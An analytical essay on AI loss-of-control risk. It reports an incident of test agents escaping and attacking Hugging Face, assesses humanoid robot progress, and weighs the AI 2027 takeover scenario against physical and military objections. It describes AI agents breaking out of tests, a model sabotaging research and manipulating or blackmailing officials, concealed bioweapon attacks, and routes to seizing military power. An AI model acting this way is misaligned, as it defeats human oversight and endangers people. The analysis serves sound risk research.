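The attack involved both human neglect and misaligned agents, and removing either would probably have prevented it. Nobody meant any harm, so it was not misuse. It was a mild loss of control. OpenAI could not stop activity it had not noticed, but it began shutting the tests down soon after the alarm of 19 July. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control more strictly and would exclude the attack.

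Dividing the danger among its sources makes little sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 tests a year, agents try to break out in 2% of them, and staff fail to stop 5% of the attempts.

- As things stand: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 escape a year.
- With agents that try half as often: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5.
- With staff who miss half as many: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.5.

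Either improvement halves the number of escapes, so neither the agents nor the staff account for a fixed share of the one that occurs.

Kaplan and Newport have the better case on responsibility, because OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and could have stopped it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes the claim in a lawsuit filed in September that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and reports that the company says the suit has no merit. But people can be responsible for a danger that they cannot remove just by correcting their mistakes. The outdated entry that contributed to the Minab strike would have stayed corrected once someone had fixed it. OpenAI's staff fixed the weaknesses they found in early July, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the tests restarting.

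## Humanoid robots and the problem of hands

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to handle physical objects, but an AI system that kept its own power plants and chip factories running would need machines that could. Richards and colleagues based much of their case against human extinction from AI on the slow progress of robotics. Humanoid robots are the most direct attempt to remove that limit, because a machine with a person's shape and skill could take over existing jobs without anyone redesigning the workplace. So far, humanoids have the shape but only a small fraction of the skill, and their hands are the weakest part.

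### How many there are and where they go

Market researchers roughly agree on how many humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global estimates about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total above 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone, but 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that it did not disclose how it counted.

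Most of these robots do not do ordinary work. IDC found that about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. Counterpoint Research found that 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, a combined total of about 4,000 robots in six months. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025 and had five million in operation. At that rate, factories install about 75 conventional robots over six months for every humanoid that goes to a factory or warehouse.

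Chinese companies make at least 95% of humanoids. In 2025 the American companies Apptronik, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped only tens of units, according to IDC data published by IT Brief UK. Figure now says it has built more than 350 of its latest model.

Koetsier reports that the average price of a humanoid robot fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Prices vary widely because many of the robots are small models for research and entertainment. The Chinese company UBTECH took in about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services in 2025, or more than $100,000 per robot. 1X's home robot, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It has only basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder chores.

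Humanoids generally run for only a few hours on a charge, but this matters less than it used to. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* notes that UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery.

### Speed and failure rates

The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, Figure's robot placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours of operation, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's wireless coverage. In August 2026 a BMW vice president said the humanoids on trial there were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

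Robots do better on narrower jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called the G2 that took as little as 12.9 seconds to tap holes in a seat-belt part, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker. Its manufacturer says that in another trial the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. One perfect shift doesn't establish that the robot is reliable, because companies tend to publicize their best results, and even a robot that averaged three errors a shift would have a perfect shift about one time in twenty.

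Homes are much harder because every home is different. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its robots. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere but had never seen these rooms or the objects in them. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 极客公园, gives the full results.

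| Chore | What the robot had to do | Successes in 140 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Arrange the pillows and duvet and cover the bed | 94 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 (40%) |

Overall, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%). Figure counted a trial as a failure if the robot ran out of time or if a person had to step in for safety. The robots were also slow. In one video, a robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

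Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robots failed nearly half the time and said that useful work requires reliability as well as flexibility. Figure's scoring was strict, though. A robot with an independent 94% chance of success on each toy will clear a room of 14 toys in only about 40% of trials. Similarly, a 62% success rate with four towels implies about 89% per towel.

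Zhao's own company reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two companies ran different tests, but it suggests that robots can fold cloth and that the failures in Figure's trials came partly from working in unfamiliar places.

### Brooks's argument about touch

The most detailed case against humanoids is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks started building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and one of his later companies sold thousands of robots to factories. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has a financial interest in the question.

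Brooks begins by arguing that if a robot cannot do everything a person does, a simpler machine designed for the job will usually be cheaper. Humanoids therefore need something close to human dexterity to make business sense. Engineers have pursued that for more than sixty years, but factories still rely mainly on two-fingered grippers and suction cups because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

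Companies building humanoid robots hope that machine learning will solve the problem, as it did with speech, images and language. Brooks replies that those successes depended on engineers first putting the raw data into a suitable form. Speech recognition, for example, builds on what telephone engineers learned about which parts of a sound a listener needs. Touch has no comparable tradition, since nobody has developed a good way to record, store and replay it.

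He then argues that people cannot do without touch. In a Swedish experiment, a volunteer took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With anaesthetized fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla were planning to teach their robots mainly from videos of people doing chores, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. The early results in Figure's *Project Go-Big* were for walking to places on command, which does not test dexterity. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. Most learn to react to what they sense at each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids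 "even with minimal dexterity" is more than ten years away.

The match experiment doesn't fully support this. The volunteer lit the match despite having no time to get used to numb fingertips, so the experiment shows that losing touch makes people slow and clumsy rather than helpless. A reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and find the right object by feel. This is a good reply if robots must do everything people do, but "minimal dexterity" is a much lower standard.

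His essay separately warns about the danger of walking humanoids. Today's humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct their balance, and if one falls anyway, its metal legs can swing with great force. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as tall is about eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. A simple fall releases about sixteen times the energy, because the weight also drops twice as far. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

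A commenter on the essay who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics replied that companies can keep humanoids behind barriers, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter also said that a version safe enough to work beside people in industry was at most 24 months away, which means by autumn 2027. BMW's barriers solve the immediate problem, but a robot that has to stay away from people cannot simply take over a job among them.

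### The data gap

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written. No similar record exists of robots handling objects. In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Round numbers give a similar result:

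- 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) is about 11 trillion words.
- At 240 words a minute, day and night, reading them would take about 87,000 years.

Treating this reading time as a data gap for robots requires assuming that an hour of robot experience teaches about as much as an hour of reading, and that robots need as much training as language models. Nobody knows whether either is true. The figure is also for a single robot. Ten thousand robots working nonstop would collect 100,000 years of experience in ten years, although much of it would be repetitive.

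Figure is trying to close the gap by paying people to film themselves doing everyday tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that people upload 4.9 years of human work every day and that the company is on a path to a hundred times as much. Index would take about 56 years to collect 100,000 years of work at the present rate, and less than seven months at a hundred times that rate.

So the gap could close quickly if an hour of video were as useful as an hour of robot experience. Goldberg doubts that it is, because video doesn't reveal a person's exact movements and reconstructing three dimensions from two is hard. Brooks would add that video doesn't record touch.

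However, robots may need much less data than Goldberg's comparison suggests. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest language models were trained on, mostly through the eyes. Robots can therefore look short of data when it is measured in time, as Goldberg does, but well supplied when it is measured by the amount of information, as LeCun does. A child learns to handle toys in a few years, so Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is better evidence of how inefficiently today's AI learns than of how long robots will take.

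### What the newer models can do

*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that the biggest challenge is generalization rather than dexterity. Generalization is the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, and it is where robot models have improved most noticeably.

The company's later model, described by Ai, Amin and colleagues in *π0.7*, learned from many kinds of robots, videos of people and even failed attempts. Failures would normally teach a robot bad habits. The researchers avoided this by labelling each example with its speed, quality and mistakes, then asking the trained model for a fast, high-quality performance. The model also receives pictures, generated by a separate AI model, of what the scene should look like a few moments later.

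According to Ai and colleagues, the model can make espresso, peel vegetables and follow instructions in kitchens it has never seen. It folded a T-shirt with a robot that had no training in folding laundry. It did as well as expert human operators did when they first tried the task with that robot by remote control. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance new to it, while a person coached it step by step.

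The model does all of this without a sense of touch, using only cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. That is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, since peeling a vegetable seems to require at least minimal dexterity. It doesn't refute his narrower claim about video, because people also taught the model by operating robots directly. Physical Intelligence found that a model makes better use of human video after training on a large and varied set of robot data, so video may work better as a supplement to a robot's own experience than as a replacement for it.

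Figure's trials provide the best evidence that video helps. A second model, which the company trained on the same examples of the three chores but not first on Index, succeeded in about 9% of trials, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, so the robots apparently learned something general from people's behaviour.

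However, these chores hardly test the argument about touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explained that towels and T-shirts suit today's robots because the work needs little force and only one to three centimetres of precision, and a camera can show whether the grip is right. Holson proposes harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

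Figure no longer relies on cameras alone. Its *Introducing Helix 02* says that touch sensors and cameras in the palms of its newest robot let it pick out individual pills, which was not possible before. This fits Brooks's view that delicate work requires touch, but it suggests that companies can add some touch sensing without waiting ten years.

Robots can also practise in simulation, where a fall does no damage and thousands of attempts can run at once. Simulation has worked very well for legs. At Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) attributes this to extensive practice in simulation, along with recordings of human movement. Simulation has helped hands less, because simulators model friction and soft materials poorly, and handling objects constantly involves both.

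Figure also reports that each doubling of the Index data reduced the model's error in predicting a robot's next movement, and that the trend was regular enough to forecast the result of the largest training run. That makes further improvement likely. But the company did not publish a similar trend for completed chores, and small errors can still ruin a task with many steps.

### How the two forecasts have fared

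Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, made the best-known optimistic forecast when he told journalists in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were "a few-years-away problem" rather than five years away. Nvidia sells chips and simulation software to robot makers, so Huang has a financial interest too.

Neither forecast's deadline has passed. If "a few years" means two to four, Huang's falls between March 2027 and March 2029. Brooks's ten years end in September 2035, although a single profitable humanoid with some dexterity could prove him wrong much sooner.

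The market trend favours Huang's forecast. According to IDC, the share of humanoids going to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres fell from 83.8% to 69% in a year. If both figures cover the first half of the year, the number going elsewhere rose about tenfold, from roughly 760 to 7,750. But many of those robots are in shops and tourist sites or on trial in factories, and no robot on sale comes close to doing whatever a household or factory needs. Huang's forecast would require reliability to improve much faster than anyone has shown.

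Brooks's forecast is more likely to be wrong than its date suggests. Aitu, a Chinese company, makes robots that separate pieces of slippery fabric and position them for sewing. While the robots were still in trials, Aitu told Xinhua that they succeed 97% of the time with one type of fabric and estimated that they could pay for themselves in about 18 months. Its general manager says the robots cannot yet run a whole production process without people. But if a garment factory confirmed the savings, it would be hard to deny that the robots were profitable and had minimal dexterity.

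Brooks could answer that such machines are not really humanoids. He predicts that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but that they will have wheels, grippers and one to three arms. This is already partly true: IDC counts wheeled models as humanoids and expects them to grow fastest. Car companies have reached similar conclusions. General Motors' product chief said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are", and Ben Armstrong of MIT called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Brooks may therefore be right about the human shape but too pessimistic about useful robots.

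### What better software could fix

When a robot fails at a task, remote control can help show whether the cause is its software or its hardware. If a skilled person can do the task by operating the robot, its body is good enough and only its software falls short. If the person cannot, the problem is probably in the robot's hands, sensors or motors, or in the operator's controls.

A reader of Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* used this idea to argue that vastly better AI would advance robotics quickly. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, and a more capable AI should learn at least as fast. Better software could also recover from mistakes, plan ahead and learn more from each example. 极客公园 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 has already raised expectations, because it can attempt an unfamiliar task, detect what went wrong and try something else, while conventional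 robot models may repeat the failed movement.

Robot hands are much weaker and less sensitive than human hands. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while one of the most advanced five-fingered robot hands can carry only 4 kilograms. A hand made by the Chinese company Unitree has 94 touch sensors, compared with about 17,000 receptors in a human hand. Small electric motors are weak for their weight and waste much of their energy as heat. Researchers are working on artificial skin, synthetic muscles and replacements for gearboxes, but most of this work is at an early stage.

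AI can speed up such research by suggesting materials and designs, and better AI would probably reduce the number of failed prototypes. But somebody must still build each prototype and test whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use, and a successful design needs a factory to produce it. How fast robot numbers could then grow depends on factories and materials as much as on hands.

Many machines don't need a human-like hand. Drones fly without one, software can steer a truck or an excavator, and the five million robots already in factories weld, lift and pack with specialized tools. This weakens the claim that physical limits will hold AI back, at least where people can arrange the work around the machine, as they do on an assembly line. Repairs are harder to arrange this way. A technician replacing a leaking pipe behind a chip-making machine may have to work by touch, in a space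 that wasn't designed for robots, on a fault nobody has seen before. Brooks's argument about hands is strongest for this kind of work, and the machines that AI depends on need a lot of it.

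## The AI 2027 takeover scenario and the physical objections to it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story of how AI could kill everyone, depends on machines that build, supply and repair one another. It has two endings, one in which people keep control and one in which AI kills nearly all of them in mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant it as a prediction rather than advice, and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go.

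### The branch that ends in extinction

In AI 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 its models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. That autumn, staff find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that could expose its aims. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

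Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It advises members of Congress, the Cabinet and military leaders, and by mid-2028 officials almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace deal that replaces them both with a joint successor, Consensus-1. People celebrate the deal without realising that it serves the AIs. The following year Consensus-1 kills humanity because people are in the way of its factories.

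The story requires at least six things to happen in the physical world:

1. People build new factories in special economic zones, following AI's instructions through phones and smart glasses.
2. The factories make robots that help to build more factories, and output reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028.
3. The robot economy learns to supply its own raw materials and energy.
4. The American and Chinese armed forces let AI operate new weapons without a person approving each decision.
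5. Factories spread to new zones around the world and large parts of the ocean, and then, in about three months of 2030, across prairies and ice caps.
6. Consensus-1 secretly releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

People permit the first five and do much of the early work themselves. Only the last has to happen in secret, although the AIs hide their aims throughout.

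To reach the scenario's million robots a month, output would have to grow 240-fold from the roughly 4,200 humanoids a month that IDC counted in the first half of 2026. IDC also found that shipments had grown more than fivefold in a year. At fivefold annual growth, they would reach roughly 300,000 a month by December 2028, about a third of the scenario's figure, though growth from such a small base rarely continues at the same rate. However, the scenario allows for robots of every shape and starts by converting existing factories, as the United States did in the Second World War.

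### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (their mode) for superhuman AI, but critics often treat it as a firm forecast. A note to *AI 2027* puts their medians, the dates each author thought equally likely to prove too early or too late, between 2028 and 2035. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but changing the story would have been annoying.

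Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. Data up to July 2026 raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the prediction.

In April, Kokotajlo then brought forward his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027,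 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. This roughly means that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

The change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the research speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month figure could easily be wrong.

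These updates concern work that AI does on computers. They make the scenario's 2027 events more plausible, but they are only indirect evidence about 2028 to 2030, when the scenario requires AI to turn better ideas into factories.

### Wrong parts, slow boats and prototypes

George Hotz, whose company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, thinks people who work only with software underestimate that difficulty. He wrote *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) in response to a later scenario by the same group. He says suppliers send the wrong part, or one that fails after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven that solders them to a circuit board. Sea freight from China takes three weeks, and making a chip takes three months, even with people "barely in the loop". He also asks whether the group considered barnacles when it put data centres in the ocean.

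Hotz is right that replacing people with faster thinkers would save little of this time. But a factory works on huge numbers of chips at once, so the three-month wait for each chip mainly limits how often engineers can learn from one design before making the next. Between the start of 2028 and mid-2030 there would be time for ten of these rounds in a row, each of which could test many designs. An AI that needed thirty rounds could still finish, but five years after the scenario's deadline.

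The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues more broadly in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that designers have to test ideas with real materials, fail and revise, because no amount of superintelligence could simulate the behaviour of real objects well enough to avoid this. He was disputing forecasts that AI will make rich economies grow by 10 to 20% a year. The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles every year, which is 100% growth, so his objection applies even more strongly to that scenario.

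Read literally, his claim rules out only an AI that needs no experiments at all. The scenario requires much less, since better simulation could halve the number of failed prototypes without eliminating them. An AI could also use existing machines, such as excavators, drones and chemical plants, which people developed through a century of trial and error.

Fukuyama's political argument may be harder to answer. Many poor cities lack clean water even though engineers know how to provide it, because residents don't want to pay, municipal workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs profit from the shortage. He thinks a superintelligent machine could understand these problems but not overcome them. In the scenario, governments waive the usual rules because they fear losing an arms race, and workers come to the zones for very high salaries, both of which have precedents in wartime. It's much less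 obvious that every country would host such zones a year later, when the arms race had ended.

### How fast robots could multiply

How much these delays matter depends on how quickly robots could make more robots. As an illustration, if 100,000 capable robots exist and an AI needs a billion to do without people, the number of robots must grow 10,000-fold, which takes about 13.3 doublings.

- One doubling a year: about 13 years.
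- One doubling a quarter: about 3 years.

Starting with a million robots instead of 100,000 would save the AI only 3.3 doublings, so the starting number matters less than it might seem. The number of robots it would ultimately need is also a guess. If ten million were enough, the AI would need only 6.6 doublings from 100,000.

*AI 2027* gives a doubling time of about a year for an independent robot economy in 2028, and a shorter one while it can trade with people. It compares this with the world economy, which now doubles about every twenty years, and with a car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. It adds that insects and plants can double in weeks, so a superintelligence might eventually make the robot economy grow much faster.

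The car factory is a weak comparison because a factory that makes its own weight in cars has not reproduced itself. A robot economy would also have to reproduce the companies that supply the factory's steel, chips and machine tools, along with their mines and power stations. One slow part of this supply chain could limit the growth of everything else. If robot bodies doubled every quarter but the supply of chips to run them doubled every two years, most of the new robots would soon sit idle for lack of chips. Insects show that physics permits fast copying, but they evolved over hundreds of millions of years and eat food that grows without their help.

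The scenario's 2030 date also probably requires robot production to grow considerably faster than one doubling a year. If factories made a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and their output doubled every year, they would add about 32 million by mid-2030. If each robot worked day and night and did the work of four people, together they would replace fewer than 130 million workers, out of more than three billion in the world. An economy without people could manage with far fewer workers, because it would not need farms, schools or hospitals, but 130 million still seems low for an economy that covers the prairies. With output doubling every quarter, the factories would add about 270 million robots by mid-2030, which fits the scenario better.

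### Supply chains and detection

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could have the wrong goals. He complains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. He thinks they treat the physical world as something to hack, and assume that a superintelligence could copy global supply chains overnight or prepare an attack on every continent without anyone noticing.

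The complaint that the attack is covered too briefly is fair, since *AI 2027* gives it only a few sentences. The word "overnight" is less fair, because the factories grow in public for two years with government support. The final expansion does look rushed, since it spreads across prairies and ice caps in about three months. Hauling that much material so far takes time however clever the planner is, so Kaveh's point about supply chains is strongest here.

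His point about detection applies to the last step, in which a dozen biological weapons have to reach major cities and infect almost everyone before anyone raises the alarm. Somebody might notice a strange order, a sick technician or an unfamiliar sequence in a routine test. Keeping the attack secret would be very hard for an AI today, but easier in the scenario's 2030, when AI runs the laboratories and advises the officials who would investigate. Detection therefore protects people only as long as they can look for threats independently of AI and act on what they find.

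Kaveh also thinks writers on AI safety are wrong to apply an intuition from chess to the physical world, namely that we can be sure a much stronger player will win without knowing how. Kokotajlo and his co-authors do compare forecasting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting a better player's moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king cannot beat a beginner with a king and a queen. Kaveh is right about an AI that starts with almost no physical resources, but *AI 2027* is largely a story about people giving an AI those resources.

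### Three routes to military power

Steckler, the former Army officer who studied the barriers to military AI, doubts that armed forces would do so. He wrote *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) partly in reply to Cotra's view that the Hugging Face attack went a long way toward a takeover. He takes loss of control seriously but thinks getting from hacking to military power is much harder than many people suggest. An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight.

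The size and age of the American military are obstacles to the first route. It has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones still need people to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

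Replacing all this would take a long time. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made horses obsolete, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. But these examples come mostly from peacetime, and Ukraine has shown how quickly an army fighting for survival can adopt drones. *AI 2027* relies on fear of China to produce similar urgency without a war. Such fear might speed up purchases of new weapons, but it would not remove the old ones, and an AI that controlled only the new weapons would still have to defeat everything else.

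An AI that built its own arsenal could use automated factories or persuade people to work for it, but it would face all of Hotz's problems with parts and prototypes. A weapons factory also cannot be hidden or moved, so a suspicious government could cut off its electricity or bomb it. The third route, which avoids factories, is to threaten, blackmail or charm leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or to gain control of something so dangerous, such as nuclear weapons, that nobody dares to resist. But the troops would have to obey, and some would question a sudden order to surrender, as Petrov questioned his computer. A nuclear threat would also be less believable from an AI that still relied on people for electricity, since a nuclear war could destroy its power supply.

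Steckler argues that an AI would have to overcome many obstacles, which would take long enough for the world to become more alert to the danger. He doesn't regard any single obstacle as insurmountable.

### Power without an army of robots

People who fear a takeover reply that an AI need not defeat two million troops if it can influence the people who command them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 trades favours with politicians, gives excellent advice and occasionally blackmails an official when it is sure of not being caught. *AI 2027* says the story would still work if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, because Agent-5 has to win over the leadership of a superpower and keep its trust for two years. But the general point is sound, because a government can give away a lot of power even if the AI has no extraordinary powers of persuasion.

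An AI could also hire people, possibly without revealing who employs them. The Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October had local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Concealing a large project is harder. If 1,000 people worked on one and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of understanding it and telling the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. Splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces would reduce each person's chance of understanding it. A warning may also achieve nothing. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board in June and let the test continue, and in *AI 2027* the company carries on after a whistleblower tells the press about Agent-4.

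A hostile AI could also use weapons that people have already automated. A RAND paper on robots warns that a software update might be enough to make millions of them serve such an AI. The AI would not have to build an army, because companies and households would already have bought the robots. The same paper says that known good practice for protecting networked machines could reduce the danger. For example, a factory could require a person to press a physical button before any robot accepts new software. Steckler's point about disconnected equipment then applies to robots too, but only if their owners accept the inconvenience.

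Finally, an AI could wait. Consensus-1 holds off for a long time because every month makes it stronger and people more trusting. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues more generally that an AI in secure control would have no reason to hurry and could take billions of years over its plans, so a delay like the three-week boat journey would hardly matter.

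Waiting is much riskier for an AI that does not yet have secure control. Companies replace their models every few months, a rival AI may appear, and engineers may find a way to read the first AI's intentions. Agent-4 deals with replacement by designing a successor that shares its goals, which AI 2027 describes as a difficult technical problem. It also needs a long run of luck, because the humans have to keep missing or dismissing the evidence. Waiting answers Hotz and Kaveh's objection about how long factories and freight take, but it gives people more time to discover what the AI is doing.

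### Disabling people is easier than replacing them

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing disabling humanity with outlasting it. An AI could disable humanity by taking over its governments or wrecking its societies. To outlast humanity, it would also have to replace human labour. That requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that can generate their own power, make their own chips and carry out their own repairs without human workers. If an AI killed everyone before then, it would stop running once the power stations failed.

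In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how a three-person team at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. The team concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves and keep working after society collapsed, with no people to support it.

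The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They ended up judging extinction immensely hard to bring about but possible. They concluded that an AI would fail unless it was self-sufficient, aimed at extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, and persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing.

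Astral Codex Ten explains the 2030 date in *AI 2027* as the point by which AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches a similar view through a different scenario, in which an AI first rules a country secretly through human puppets, then builds robots there, including humanoids to operate machines designed for people. The AI would be most vulnerable to outside attack during this construction, and other AIs could use the time to take over other countries.

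An AI could become self-sufficient without copying the whole world economy. Chips keep working for years, so an AI with a large stock of them could start with robots that only kept some power stations and data centres running. It could then learn to make new chips before the old ones failed. Even this smaller task includes much of the awkward repair work that today's robots cannot do.

AI's dependence on people protects them well against extinction, but it protects their authority much less. An AI that controlled a government could leave everyone alive and employed, as human dictators usually do, and it would not need to be able to do their work itself. The need for human labour would give people some bargaining power, because they could strike or cut the cables, but to use it they would have to know that the AI was in charge and agree on a response.

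The protection against extinction also assumes that the AI wants to survive. Some of the agents in the July intrusion were willing to ruin their own runs to help others. An AI that cared about some goal more than its own future, or that misjudged how much it needed people, might attack before it could manage without them. If the RAND team is right, such an attack would probably leave survivors, but it could still kill billions.

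### Multiplying the steps

Steckler's conclusion depends on multiplying probabilities, since a takeover that needs many unlikely events is much less likely than any one of them. Marcus reasons similarly in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, arguing that each successive passage describes something less likely to happen on schedule. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each of the six physical steps has the same chance of happening once the earlier ones have.

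- At 50% each: 0.5⁶ = 1.6%.
- At 90% each: 0.9⁶ = 53%.

The second line assumes that a very capable AI makes every step likely. Raising the probability of each step from 50% to 90% makes the combined probability 34 times higher, so the argument is largely inconclusive until someone can say which figure is closer to the truth.

The steps also share a cause, since each depends on how capable the AI is. An AI able to run a robot factory brilliantly would probably be good at politics too. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be capable enough to give each of the six steps a 90% chance or only a 50% chance. The chance that all six happen is then the average of 53% and 1.6%, or about 27%. Averaging the odds for each step first gives 70%, and multiplying six of those together gives only 12%. Treating the steps as independent would therefore understate the danger by more than half.

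There may also be more than one route. Three independent routes with a 1.6% chance each give a 4.6% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the routes are related, and a failed attempt on one would put people on guard against the others and prompt governments to act.

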